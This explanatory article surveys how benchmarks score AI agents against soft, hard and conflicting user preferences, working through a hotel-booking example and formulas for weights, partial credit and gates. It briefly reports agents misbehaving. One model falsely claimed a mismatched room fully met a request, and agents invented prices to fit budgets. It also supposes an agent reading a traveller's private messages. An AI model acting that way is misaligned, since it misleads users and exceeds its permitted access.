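# Scoring partial satisfaction of soft and conflicting user preferences

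## What are soft preferences, and when do they conflict?

A soft preference is a wish that counts in a result's favor when met but does not rule the result out when unmet. A hard constraint is a requirement that every acceptable result must meet. People who delegate an errand to an AI agent (a program built around a language model that can search, compare and book) tend to express both together. Anyone judging the agent's work then has to score or rank what it returned against wishes of unequal importance, which is difficult because those wishes often can't all be met at once.

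The problem is older than language models. *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2008) describes it for university timetables, where it is a constraint that a teacher cannot teach two classes at the same hour, but only a preference that the teacher would rather not work on Fridays. If the planner enters every preference as a constraint, there may be no feasible timetable. If the planner leaves preferences out, there is no way to tell which feasible timetables are better.

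### The parts of a request

A traveller might ask an agent for a non-smoking hotel room for two on two fixed nights. Above all, the traveller wants the hotel to be quiet. They would also like it to be cheap and within ten minutes' walk of the station, and a gym would be nice. The dates, the number of guests and the non-smoking requirement are hard constraints, while the other four wishes are soft preferences.

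Agents can mistake a soft preference for a hard requirement, or the reverse. The test in *First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 3,500 screenshots of shopping, booking and ride-hailing apps, each paired with a request that mixes "must-have" and "nice-to-have" requirements. In one example, the user wanted a room for two at no more than $300 and preferred a rating of at least 8.5. The model treated the rating as mandatory and replied that no room was available.

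A classical constraint has two states, satisfied or violated, and a preference needs more levels than that, as Rossi and colleagues point out. A degree of satisfaction is a number from 0 to 1 that says how far a result meets one preference. On their sample menu, fish with white wine rates 1, fish with red wine 0.8, and meat with white wine 0.3. For the hotel, a room on a courtyard might rate 1 for quiet, a room on a side street 0.6 and a room above a nightclub 0. (The menu also shows a complication: how good white wine is depends on the main course. The hotel wishes are simpler, since the value of a gym does not hang on the distance to the station.)

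A weight is a number that sets how much one preference counts in a score relative to the others. Suppose the traveller gives quiet a weight of 5, the station and the price 2 each, and the gym 1. The scale is arbitrary, so 50, 20, 20 and 10 would work the same way. Smaller preferences can add up: the station, price and gym together have a weight of 5, as much as quiet alone.

A priority, by contrast, is a place in a rank order, and no number of lower-ranked wishes can outweigh a higher one. *An Incremental Constraint Solver* (Freeman-Benson, Maloney and Borning, 1990) uses such an order to lay out graphics on a screen. Programmers label each constraint either "required" or with one of several strengths. Any solution that satisfies all the required constraints is admissible. To compare two admissible solutions, the method starts with the strongest level and works down until it finds one where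 they satisfy different constraints. The better solution satisfies every constraint at that level that the other does, and at least one more. If each satisfies a constraint there that the other misses, neither is better, so an order of priorities can leave a choice open.

Ju and colleagues rank rooms and products in a similar way. They first discard every candidate that fails a must-have, then keep those that meet the top nice-to-have, then those that also meet the next one, and so on. If no remaining candidate meets a nice-to-have, applying this filter literally would empty the list, so a usable version has to skip that nice-to-have.

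Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) do not use the words "hard" and "must" consistently. In *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, a missed "hard" preference scores 0, but the rest of the result still earns credit. A missed soft preference keeps part of its score. For example, one traveller would like a king-size room but would be 7/10 satisfied without it. Missing the room therefore loses 0.3 of a point, while missing a hard preference loses a whole point, so the two kinds of preference differ only in weight. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts wishes into must, prefer, avoid and reject, and gives two points for a satisfied "must" and one for a satisfied lesser wish. Enough satisfied lesser wishes can make up for a broken "must", so it isn't a hard constraint in the strict sense. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang,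 Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does have strict hard constraints, because the user rejects any plan that violates a "deal-breaker", however good the plan is otherwise.

Users are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues argue that people state many wishes as strict rules when they would readily trade them. For example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly eat at a lower-rated one for less than half the price. The traveller cannot say in advance how much lower is acceptable, because that depends on which restaurants are on offer. The researchers tested this by asking 20 participants to choose, on behalf of a described traveller, between a plan that obeyed the request and one that broke it but offered something in exchange. When the traveller valued what was offered, a majority chose the rule-breaking plan in every scenario. When the traveller did not care about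 it, most participants kept to the request. The study does not show how common such trades are, because the researchers built the scenarios so that a good trade existed. But it suggests that an evaluator who treats every stated limit as a hard constraint will sometimes fail a result that the user would have been happy with.

"Soft" can also mean vague. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) calls a description soft when its wording is imprecise and allows several defensible readings. "Quiet" is soft in both senses, because the traveller can live without it and nobody has said how many decibels it means. "Within ten minutes' walk" is precise but still negotiable. A vague preference must be defined before anyone can assign it a degree of satisfaction, while the weight expresses how negotiable a preference is.

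### Three kinds of conflict

Some preferences can never be satisfied together. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that must contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The sensible thing is to tell the user about the contradiction, but language models of late 2025 seldom did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of those tested, mentioned it in 45% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the text without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases when the instruction contained one or two contradictions. Both models did well when asked outright whether an instruction contained a conflict, so recognising the problem was not the main obstacle. Vague wording can make it unclear whether two instructions contradict each other at all. The annotators rewrote pairs such as "150–200 words" and "must be brief", because "brief" sets no definite limit.

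Other wishes are compatible in principle, but no available option meets them all. A hotel can be both silent and next to a station, even if the town doesn't have one yet. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) studies such cases with a catalogue of cars and requests that no car in it fully matches. In some of these tasks, the agent can get results only by dropping one particular condition. In others, dropping any single condition works, so the right choice depends on which one the user cares about least.

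Conflicting hard constraints leave no acceptable result, whereas conflicting soft preferences leave many, and the question is which is best. One user in the test by Ju and colleagues required a room with one king bed and space for four guests, and no listed room had both. The correct answer was to say so, but the model recommended a room with two double beds and claimed that it fully met the request. If the bed had been a soft preference, the same recommendation could have been a good one, provided the model described the room honestly.

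Preferences can also conflict between people. One friend wants museums and the other the beach, though each could have a perfect holiday alone. Cheng and colleagues wrote 650 group-travel tasks, of which 77.4% contain at least one conflict within the group, with a mean of 7.52 conflicts per task. These figures reflect how they built the benchmark and are weak evidence of how often real groups disagree. Their agents can ask someone to compromise or can split the group for part of the trip, at a penalty. Conflicts between people add a difficulty because one person's weights don't determine how much another person should count. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent with several users therefore needs an explicit rule for arbitration, and without one it may favour whoever words a request most assertively.

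### Unknown wishes and unavailable options

An agent can also disappoint a user without any conflict, because it never learned what the user wanted. Kurmaz separates underspecification, where the request lacks information that the agent needs, from infeasibility, where the request is complete but nothing matches it. For example, an agent that doesn't know the user's shoe size should ask for it, but if it knows the size and finds it out of stock, it has to propose an alternative or report that there is none.

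*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores this choice directly. At each turn of a trip-planning conversation, the agent has to produce an itinerary, ask for clarification, or report that no solution exists. If it picks the wrong response, the evaluators record an error and do not grade the itinerary.

Some unknown preferences are harder to discover than others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, distinguish explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which an agent has to infer from behaviour or context. *ACCORD* adds "triggered" preferences, which do not exist until the agent shows the user something. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates starts to want one after seeing a shoe that has it. Asking about the runner's wishes beforehand would not have revealed this preference. In ACCORD's shopping tasks,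 Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, averaged a degree of satisfaction of about 0.80 on firm preferences that the user already had but had not mentioned, and about 0.23 on triggered ones.

A score of 0 on a preference doesn't show whether the agent failed to ask about it, asked and ignored the answer, or did everything right in a town without a suitable hotel. *ACCORD* handles the last case by giving full credit when the agent finds the fallback that the user would settle for. A benchmark that scores against the original wish would count the same result as a failure.

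### The hotel example

Suppose the traveller gives the hotel request to three agents, all of which know the four soft preferences and their weights. Each agent books a different hotel that meets the hard constraints. No hotel in town is both fully quiet and near the station.

| Soft preference | Weight | Agent A's hotel | Agent B's hotel | Agent C's hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
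| Within ten minutes' walk of the station | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cheap | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gym | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The entries under the agents are degrees of satisfaction. Agent A found a quiet, cheap hotel far from the station and without a gym. Agent B found a cheap hotel near the station with a gym, but it isn't quiet. Agent C chose a hotel that partly satisfies every preference. It might be a few minutes too far from the station, with a moderate price, some street noise and a small gym with two machines.

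Each hotel in the table beats every other on at least one of the four preferences, so any ranking depends on a judgment about how much the gains and losses matter. If one hotel were at least as good as another on all four, every sensible method would rank it higher, and the weights would be irrelevant for that pair.

### From wishes to a score

Rossi and colleagues note that people can express a preference as a level ("I like this at level 10") or as a comparison ("I like this more than that"). Evaluation methods divide in much the same way.

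A checklist, or rubric, breaks the request into criteria. A person, or a language model standing in for one (a judge model), checks the result against each criterion. The checklist score is the sum of the credit given for each criterion.

In a pairwise judgment, a person or a judge model picks the better of two results. An evaluator can combine many of these judgments into one strength score per agent, for instance with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons.

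A utility function gives every possible result a single number, its utility, that measures how good the whole result is for a particular user. The best attainable result is the one with the highest utility among the available results that meet the hard constraints. An evaluator can then judge how close the agent came to it.

Whichever method an evaluator picks, a benchmark score usually combines results twice. The first step combines an agent's scores on the preferences within a task, such as agent A's column (1, 0, 1, 0), into one number, using a rule such as a weighted sum or a minimum. Pairwise judges do this too, but implicitly. The second step combines the numbers from hundreds of tasks into one score for the agent.

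Both steps discard information. An agent that meets half of each user's preferences has the same average score, 0.5, as one that meets all the preferences of half its users and none of the others'. But their all-or-nothing rates, the share of tasks on which an agent fully meets every listed preference, are 0% and 50%. The two measures can also differ widely in practice. On the travel tasks in *ACCORD*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average score of 0.81 but met every preference in only 21% of scenarios.

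Even plain averaging can weight preferences in ways the user never asked for. *ACCORD* averages first within each booking and then across the bookings of a trip. If the user has two preferences about the flight and six about the hotel, each flight preference makes up a quarter of the trip's score and each hotel preference a twelfth.

Calling the highest-scoring agent the best "aligned" with its users means only that it best served their preferences as the metric measured them. The metric does not cover honesty, safety or the interests of anyone else, so an agent that found the perfect hotel by reading the traveller's private messages could still come first. A high score also does not guarantee satisfied users. The users in *ACCORD* are language models playing people whose preferences are fixed by the test, and the paper warns that gains on the benchmark may not carry over to real users.

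## How does a checklist turn preferences into a score?

An evaluator who scores with a checklist has to decide what to put on it, how to check each item and how much credit to give. If some criteria are hard constraints, the evaluator also needs a gate, which is a rule that withholds credit when a result breaks one of them. In the hotel example, these choices alone can change which agent wins.

Suppose all four of the traveller's wishes count equally, and a wish earns credit only when the hotel fully meets it. Agent B's hotel meets three of the four and scores 0.75. Agent A's meets two and scores 0.50. Agent C's hotel, which meets each wish 60% of the way, scores 0, the same as a hotel that doesn't meet any wish even partly. If the evaluator instead gives credit equal to the degree of satisfaction, agent C rises to 0.60 and overtakes agent A.

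### Writing the criteria

A checklist scores only the criteria on it, so it matters where those criteria come from. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. They showed crowd workers a product, asked them to write an instruction for finding it, and had them tick the attributes and options they had mentioned. The ticked items and a price limit became the checklist. Each request describes a product in the shop, so at least one purchase earns full marks, and no request contains conflicting wishes.

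Other evaluators start from what people need but do not say. *MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 cases from the anonymised logs of a map service. It infers what people wanted from what they did after a query, and keeps only the needs that an agent could have inferred before seeing that behaviour. For example, someone who has just arrived by train and asks how to get to a hospital probably has no car, so a driving route would answer the question but not help. Language models drafted the criteria, and human experts corrected and finalised them.

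A fixed list of criteria can also be too narrow. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChinaTravel*, collected travel requests from more than a thousand people and found wishes that earlier benchmarks had no category for, such as spending at most 1,000 yuan on meals. They addressed this with a small Python-like programming language in which an evaluator can build new criteria from basic parts. The meal criterion becomes a short program that adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner in the plan and checks whether the total is within 1,000 yuan.

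In the same language, a soft preference is a program that returns a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the number of attractions or the minutes spent in transit. It has no arbitrary cut-off for being met, but minutes and attractions can't be added together. When two preferences apply, Shao and colleagues therefore compare plans instead of scoring them. A plan wins if it is better on one quantity and no worse on the other, and if neither plan wins, they record a tie. Every comparison in the hotel example would be a tie under this rule, because each hotel beats each of the others on something.

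### Adding up the credit

Yao and colleagues score a purchase with one formula:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price within limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The price check is worth 1 if the product is within the limit and 0 if it is not. One of their users wants black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than $90. That request has four items: two attributes, one option and the price. An agent scores 3/4 if it buys the right shoe in the wrong colour, and also if it buys the right shoe in the right colour but spends $200. The formula cannot reflect that many users would forgive the wrong colour much sooner than the high price.

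The type match is a multiplier of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 that lowers the score when a product has the requested attributes but is the wrong type of product. Butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two. Without the multiplier, an agent that bought one instead of the other could get a perfect score.

The best agent of 2022 averaged 62.4 out of 100 on this reward but earned full marks on only 28.7% of the instructions. Human experts averaged 82.1 and earned full marks on 59.6%. Anyone who reads the average as a success rate would think the agent satisfied more than twice as many users as it did.

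### Meeting most wishes or meeting all of them

The gap is wider when the lists are longer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, asked agents for trips of three to seven days and checked each plan against eight rules of common sense, plus whatever the user had required. They report two rates for each group of constraints:

micro pass rate = constraints met, over all plans ÷ constraints that apply, over all plans

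macro pass rate = plans that meet all their constraints ÷ number of plans

The micro rate is the share of constraints met across all plans, so a plan with ten constraints counts twice as much as a plan with five. The macro rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint in one group. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint in both groups.

When researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, all the information it needed for the test tasks, its plans met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints. Only 15.2% of the plans met all eight, and the final pass rate was 4.4%. Within months, Shao and colleagues recount, other researchers reached 97% by having a language model extract the constraints and a formal verification tool produce the plan. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still reports the same micro, macro and final pass rates.

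Most of the drop from 80.6% to 15.2% comes from requiring the agent to meet every constraint at once. If an agent meets each of n wishes with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. For eight constraints at 80.6% each, that gives about 18%, close to the 15.2% that Xie and colleagues observed. An agent that meets each wish 90% of the time fully satisfies 66% of users with four wishes, 31% of users with eleven, and 12% of users with twenty. To fully satisfy 90% of users with eleven wishes, it would have to meet each wish about 99% of the time.

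Independence is only a convenient assumption. With eleven wishes that each fail in 10% of tasks, the all-or-nothing rate can be anywhere from 0, if the failures are spread across every task, to 90%, if they all fall on the same tasks. The rate also can't exceed the agent's success rate on any single requirement. GPT-4-Turbo respected hotels' minimum-stay rules in only 29% to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, so its macro rate could not have exceeded about a third.

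An all-or-nothing rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the checklist. Two benchmarks with checklists of different lengths can report 31% and 66% for an equally reliable agent. The rate also counts a plan as a failure if it misses any single criterion. One of TravelPlanner's commonsense rules is that a trip should not include the same restaurant twice, and a plan that breaks it fails just as a plan without a hotel does. That makes sense for hard constraints, but many travellers would happily go back to a restaurant they liked.

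An average has no such built-in decline, so a fall in it is more informative. In *From Profiling to Synthesis*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can pick up preferences from long interaction histories and act on them. Each hidden preference earns 1 or 0, and a task's score is the average. Every model's score fell as the number of preferences grew, so the agents met a smaller share of the preferences when there were more of them, although the longer lists may also have contained harder ones.

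### Gates for hard constraints

Suppose a fourth agent books a smoking room in a quiet, cheap hotel that has a gym and is close to the station. The booking meets all four of the traveller's wishes but breaks one of the three hard constraints (the dates, room for two and a non-smoking room). If the evaluator puts the constraints and the wishes on the same list, the fourth agent meets six of seven criteria and scores 0.86. Agent B also meets six of seven, so the two tie, although the traveller can use only Agent B's room.

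The list of seven also raises every agent's score. Agent A rises from 0.50 to 0.71 because it got the dates, the number of guests and the non-smoking room right, as any competent agent would. In tasks where the agent fills in a booking form, Song and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the fields that depend on the user's preferences.

The strictest gate sets the score to zero when a result breaks a hard constraint. Shao and colleagues use one because an agent can appear to satisfy a user by making things up, such as prices that fit the user's budget. They count the user's requirements as met only if the plan is feasible, with trains that run and restaurants that exist in the city. On the easier tasks, one agent built on GPT-4o met 89.4% of the users' requirements before the gate was applied, but scored 0 afterward because every plan broke at least one feasibility condition.

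A gate can also be gradual. The type match in WebShop is one example, since a doubtful match cuts the reward to a half or a tenth. Bai and colleagues multiply two scores for each case:

acceptance score = share of explicit requirements met × weighted average satisfaction of implicit needs

An agent that meets none of the user's explicit requirements scores 0, however well it guesses the unspoken needs. An agent that misses one of four explicit requirements can still score 0.75, so no single requirement is strictly hard. Bai and colleagues label some implicit needs as hard, but violating one only puts a zero into the average, and meeting other needs can make up for it. Of the twelve models they tested without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest combined score, 0.67. It scored 0.91 on explicit requirements and 0.72 on implicit needs.

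A third option is to leave failures out of the average, as Chen and colleagues do in Trip+ when an agent picks the wrong kind of response. The averages for different models then cover different sets of turns. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest soft-preference score of the 18 models, 0.66, but chose the right kind of response on only 56% of turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64 and chose correctly on 85%. Chen and colleagues publish both figures, but a leaderboard showing only the preference score would rank the less dependable agent first.

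### Partial credit

The evaluator needs a scale to give credit for a partly met wish. One option is a straight line between full credit and no credit. If a walk of up to ten minutes to the station earns full credit and a twenty-minute walk earns none, a fourteen-minute walk earns 0.6. Agent C's hotel might have got its 0.6 for location this way.

Chen and colleagues score in steps instead, giving each soft preference in Trip+ 1, 0.5 or 0. For a traveller who likes a relaxed pace, three attractions on the busiest day earn 1, four earn 0.5 and five earn 0. For someone who wants a good-value hotel, a price up to the city's median earns 1, a price up to the 75th percentile earns 0.5 and a higher price earns 0. Steps are easy to check, and the middle one separates mild friction from a clear mismatch. However, they make scores jump at the thresholds. Under one rule, 240 minutes of travel within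 a city earns full credit and 241 minutes earns half. Chen and colleagues describe the values as coarse design choices. They based the topics on tourism research but did not calibrate the thresholds, and they recommend using satisfaction surveys and records of what travellers choose to do so.

The choice of scale can matter more than anything the agents did. The three hotels score as follows when all the wishes count equally:

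| How a wish earns credit | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if fully met | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half credit if partly met | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to the degree of satisfaction | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Full credit if at least half met | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Agents A and B keep the same scores, because their hotels either fully meet a wish or miss it completely. Agent C moves from last place to first. The evaluator's choice of scale therefore affects an agent that looks for compromises much more than one that satisfies some wishes and gives up on others.

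Scales can also be curved. Bai and colleagues measure how efficiently an agent reached its answer by comparing its number of turns with a reference number:

efficiency = 1 ÷ (1 + turns used ÷ reference turns)

An agent that takes the reference number of turns scores 0.5. Taking twice as many turns gives 0.33 and three times as many gives 0.25, so each further delay lowers the score by less than the one before. This kind of curve suits a preference whose first violation matters most. The scores are easy to misread, though, because 0.5 means the agent took as long as expected, and an agent that takes even one turn can't score 1.

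Some scales have a floor, so a wish earns partial credit even when the result misses it. The floor can come from the user, as with the traveller in *ACCORD* who would be 7/10 satisfied without a king-size bed. In Trip+, the evaluators set the floors. If a traveller needs rest and the plan includes no break, the plan still earns 0.5 as long as the day has fewer than five attractions. A hotel also earns 0.5 for value, half the full credit, when its price is missing.

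If every wish has the same floor, the ranking stays the same and the gaps between scores shrink. With proportional credit and a floor of 0.4 on all four wishes, agents A, B and C score 0.70, 0.85 and 0.76 instead of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60. A floor on only some wishes acts like a lower weight on those wishes and can change the ranking. If the traveller would be 7/10 satisfied without the gym and 7/10 satisfied far from the station, agent A scores 0.85, agent B 0.75 and agent C 0.74, so agent A moves from last to first.

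If a judge rates results from 1 to 5 and the evaluator divides by 5, the worst possible result still scores 0.2. Chen and colleagues, who have language models rate each itinerary from the traveller's point of view, instead subtract 1 from the average rating and divide by 4, so the worst possible result scores 0. The best model on this measure, GPT-5.4, scored 0.52, which corresponds to an average rating of about 3.1. Dividing by 5 would have given the same ratings a score of 0.61.

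A straight line also implies that a user loses as much from a miss as they gain from a hit of the same size. If people resent a noisy room more than they appreciate a silent one, the scale should be steeper at the bottom. Bai and colleagues make a related assumption, that violating a hard need reduces acceptance more than missing a soft preference does. This is plausible, but they build it into the labels rather than measure it. Their formula only partly reflects it, because a violated hard need and a complete miss on a soft preference both earn 0, so with equal weights they lower the score equally.

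### Negative points

Evaluators can also subtract points for things that nobody would think to list as a wish. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides whether the response meets it, yes or no. Meeting a negative criterion means that the response did something undesirable. The score for a conversation is

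score = points of all the criteria met, positive and negative ÷ sum of the positive points

Because the penalties appear only in the numerator, a perfect response scores 1 and a bad one can score below 0. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

The final score depends on whether clipping happens before or after averaging. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), in which a company evaluates its own medical assistant, gives pseudocode that clips each response's score before averaging. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another. Averaging these scores gives 0.2, but clipping first changes the harmful response's score to 0 and raises the average to 0.4. Clipping each response scores a dangerous answer no lower than a useless one, which defeats much of the purpose of negative points.

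### Counting the same thing twice

A fault lowers the score more than the evaluator intended when several criteria cover it. Ravichandran and colleagues show a HealthBench case about a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding after treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and subtracts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. It also gives 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of the clotting factor. Their assistant mentioned fluids and discussed the dose without giving a figure, but it did not say to call for help. It got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. One sentence at the start telling the user to call for help would have raised the score by 20 points, to 17 (0.68), even though no criterion is worth more than 10.

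In an emergency, the physicians may have wanted that. But readers can see the real weight of calling for help only if they notice that two criteria measure it. The same double counting can happen by accident in the hotel example. If an evaluator adds "good for light sleepers" and "no street noise" to the list, quiet makes up three of six criteria instead of one of four. Agent A's score rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and agent B's falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

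Trip+ has several overlapping rules about pace. For a relaxed traveller, they cover the number of attractions on the busiest day, the average number per day, the length of the day, when it starts and ends, and whether it includes a rest. An overfull day is likely to fail several of these at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, got its lowest soft-preference score, 0.39, on comfort and pace. Some problem with pace appeared in 99% of its valid plans. The plans may well have been exhausting, but it is also hard for a plan to pass this many related checks.

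Chen and colleagues limit the effect by averaging in two stages. They sort the rules into four families (comfort and pace, transport, budget, and interests), average the rules within each family, and then average the families. Suppose a plan fails all six of its comfort rules and passes the only rule in each of the other three families. A plain average gives 3/9, or 0.33, while averaging by family gives 3/4, or 0.75. Families with many rules no longer dominate the score, but the single budget rule now counts six times as much as any one comfort rule. For a traveller who cares mostly about comfort, the plain average might have been more accurate. Grouping means the weights are chosen deliberately instead of depending on how many rules each family happens to have, but they still have to match what the user cares about.

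### Errors in the checks

A checklist score also includes any mistakes made by the person or program doing the checking. Code checks consistently but literally, so the errors it makes don't go away with more test cases. Yao and colleagues rescored 200 purchases by hand and gave credit for synonyms, so that a product described as easy to carry could count as lightweight. The score for average shoppers rose from 74.9 to 76.3, and the score for expert shoppers rose from 81.5 to 89.9. The automatic score had therefore understated the gap between the two groups, which was 6.6 points when scored automatically and 13.6 when scored by hand.

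Judge models handle synonyms better and can assess wishes such as "quiet" that no database field records. Bai and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.3, with human annotators on 68 cases. For explicit requirements, the judge's score was within 0.05 of the human score in 98.4% of cases, with a mean error of 0.005. For implicit needs, which take more interpretation, it was within 0.05 in 90.6% of cases, with a mean error of 0.013. (These percentages fit totals of 63 and 64 cases better than 68, so a few cases may be missing from the comparison.) Agreement was close, but the sample is small and the annotators had the same detailed criteria as the judge. The comparison shows that the judge applies the checklist much as a person would, but it doesn't test whether the checklist captures what users want.

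Small judging errors can matter when models have close scores. The two best models on implicit needs, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, differ by 0.015, about the size of the judge's mean error on a single case. Random errors would largely cancel out over 500 cases, but errors caused by the judge favouring one model's style of answer would not.

Judges agree less when the criteria are broad impressions. In Trip+, four judge models rate itineraries on criteria such as physical comfort and stress about money. Chen and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.65 between pairs of judges, where 1 means two judges put the 18 models being evaluated in the same order. Those models' final scores all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, so small differences between judges can reorder them. The researchers use the median of the four judges' scores, which limits any one judge's influence but does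 not remove a bias they share.

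## Do the weights matter, and where should they come from?

With equal weights and proportional credit, agent B won the hotel example with 0.75, ahead of agent C with 0.60 and agent A with 0.50. The traveller's own weights are 5 for quiet, 2 each for the station and the price, and 1 for the gym. Using these weights reverses the ranking. Agent A scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.70, agent C scores 0.60, and agent B scores (2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.50.

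A small change in the weights is enough to turn one order into the other. Suppose quiet has a share q of the total weight and the other three wishes divide the rest in the ratio 2:2:1. Agent A then scores 0.4 + 0.6q, agent B scores 1 − q, and agent C scores 0.6 whatever q is. Agent A passes agent C when q reaches 33% and agent B when it reaches 37.5%, and agent B drops below agent C at 40%. If a traveller could say only that quiet is "a third of what I care about, maybe a bit more", that would not be precise enough to determine the ranking.

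Many evaluators don't consider how to weight their criteria. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), judge models using rubrics typically give each of K criteria the same weight, 1/K.

### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, a preference's weight is the number of points gained by going from the worst rating to the best, so the weights set how much of one preference can be traded for another. On the scales used earlier, a courtyard room rates 1 for quiet and a side-street room 0.6, while a ten-minute walk to the station rates 1 and a twenty-minute walk 0. With weights of 5 for quiet and 2 for the walk, a courtyard room twenty minutes away scores 5 + 0 = 5, and a side-street room ten minutes away scores 3 + 2 = 5. These weights imply that the traveller would be equally happy with either room. If the traveller clearly prefers one, the weights are wrong, even if they seemed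 sensible.

*A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states the same requirement for weighted sums in general: weights must be proportional to the relative value of a unit change on each scale, or they misstate the trade-offs people would accept. So a weight has no meaning apart from its scale. Suppose price has a weight of 2 and its scale runs from €80 a night (1) to €160 (0), so that €40 is worth one point. If the evaluator shortens the scale to end at €120, because nothing in town costs more, the weight should fall to 1, because leaving it at 2 would make every euro count double.

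People tend to adjust their weights too little when the range of outcomes changes. Participants did this in the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), though the error was smaller when the researchers used a regression procedure than when participants stated the ratios directly.

The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns civil servants against a related mistake, asking people to judge how important each criterion is from its name alone. Safety, for instance, may get a very high weight because everyone agrees it matters, even if the best and worst options are almost equally safe. The guide calls weights obtained this way invalid.

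### Swing weighting

The method that the guide recommends instead is swing weighting, which asks about the swings themselves. For the hotel it would go like this:

1. Fix the worst and best level of each wish.
2. Imagine a hotel at the worst level on all four: above a nightclub, twenty minutes from the station, €160 a night and without a gym.
3. Ask the traveller which one of these they would move to its best level if they could change only one, then which they would choose next, and so on. This ranks the swings.
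4. Give the top swing 100 points and ask what the others are worth by comparison. This traveller answers 40 for the station, 40 for the price and 20 for the gym.
5. Divide by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the same proportions as 5, 2, 2 and 1.

The ranking comes before the numbers because people repeat an order more reliably than they repeat ratings. For a long list, the guide suggests weighting the criteria within each group first, then comparing the top swings of the different groups. A criterion's final weight is its weight within the group multiplied by the group's weight. Trip+ uses family averages without this comparison, giving every family the same weight.

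A weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between any two wishes doesn't depend on a third. If the traveller answers "it depends", for example because a gym is only useful in a hotel close enough to the station to leave time for it, the assumption has probably failed. The guide advises redefining the criteria in that case. (Another possibility is a different combination rule, which the next section covers.)

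### Weights from experts, models and past choices

Few people would go through this procedure for one hotel booking, so evaluators often get weights elsewhere. Experts can set them, as the physicians did for HealthBench. That makes sense when the user can't know what matters, as with a patient describing symptoms, but less sense for tastes. A hotel inspector can rate how quiet a room is but has no special knowledge of how much this traveller minds noise. The Government Analysis Function likewise has subject experts advise on how well each option performs, while the people whose preferences count supply the weights.

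A language model can also guess the weights, most simply by assigning a number to each criterion. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model compare two criteria at a time and pick the more important one. The model compares every pair in both orders, because its answer can depend on which criterion comes first. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion gets a fixed ratio over the other, such as 3. Otherwise the ratio is 1.

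These ratios form a square table M, and the weights w are the solution of

M w = λ w

with the largest possible λ, known as the principal eigenvector. To see why this works, suppose every ratio in the table were exactly wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying row i by the weights gives wᵢ once for each of the K criteria, or K × wᵢ in total, so the true weights solve the equation with λ = K. Real answers seldom fit this well. If quiet beats the station and the station beats the gym, each by a ratio of 3, quiet should beat the gym by 9, but the table says 3. Any inconsistency pushes λ above K. When the excess is large, Yang and colleagues have the model compare all the pairs again, with its earlier answers and reasons in view.

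Suppose a model puts quiet first, the station and the price equal second, and the gym last. The resulting weights depend on the fixed ratio:

| Source of the weights | Quiet | Station | Price | Gym | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Traveller, by swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
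| Model's comparisons, ratio 2 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model's comparisons, ratio 3 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

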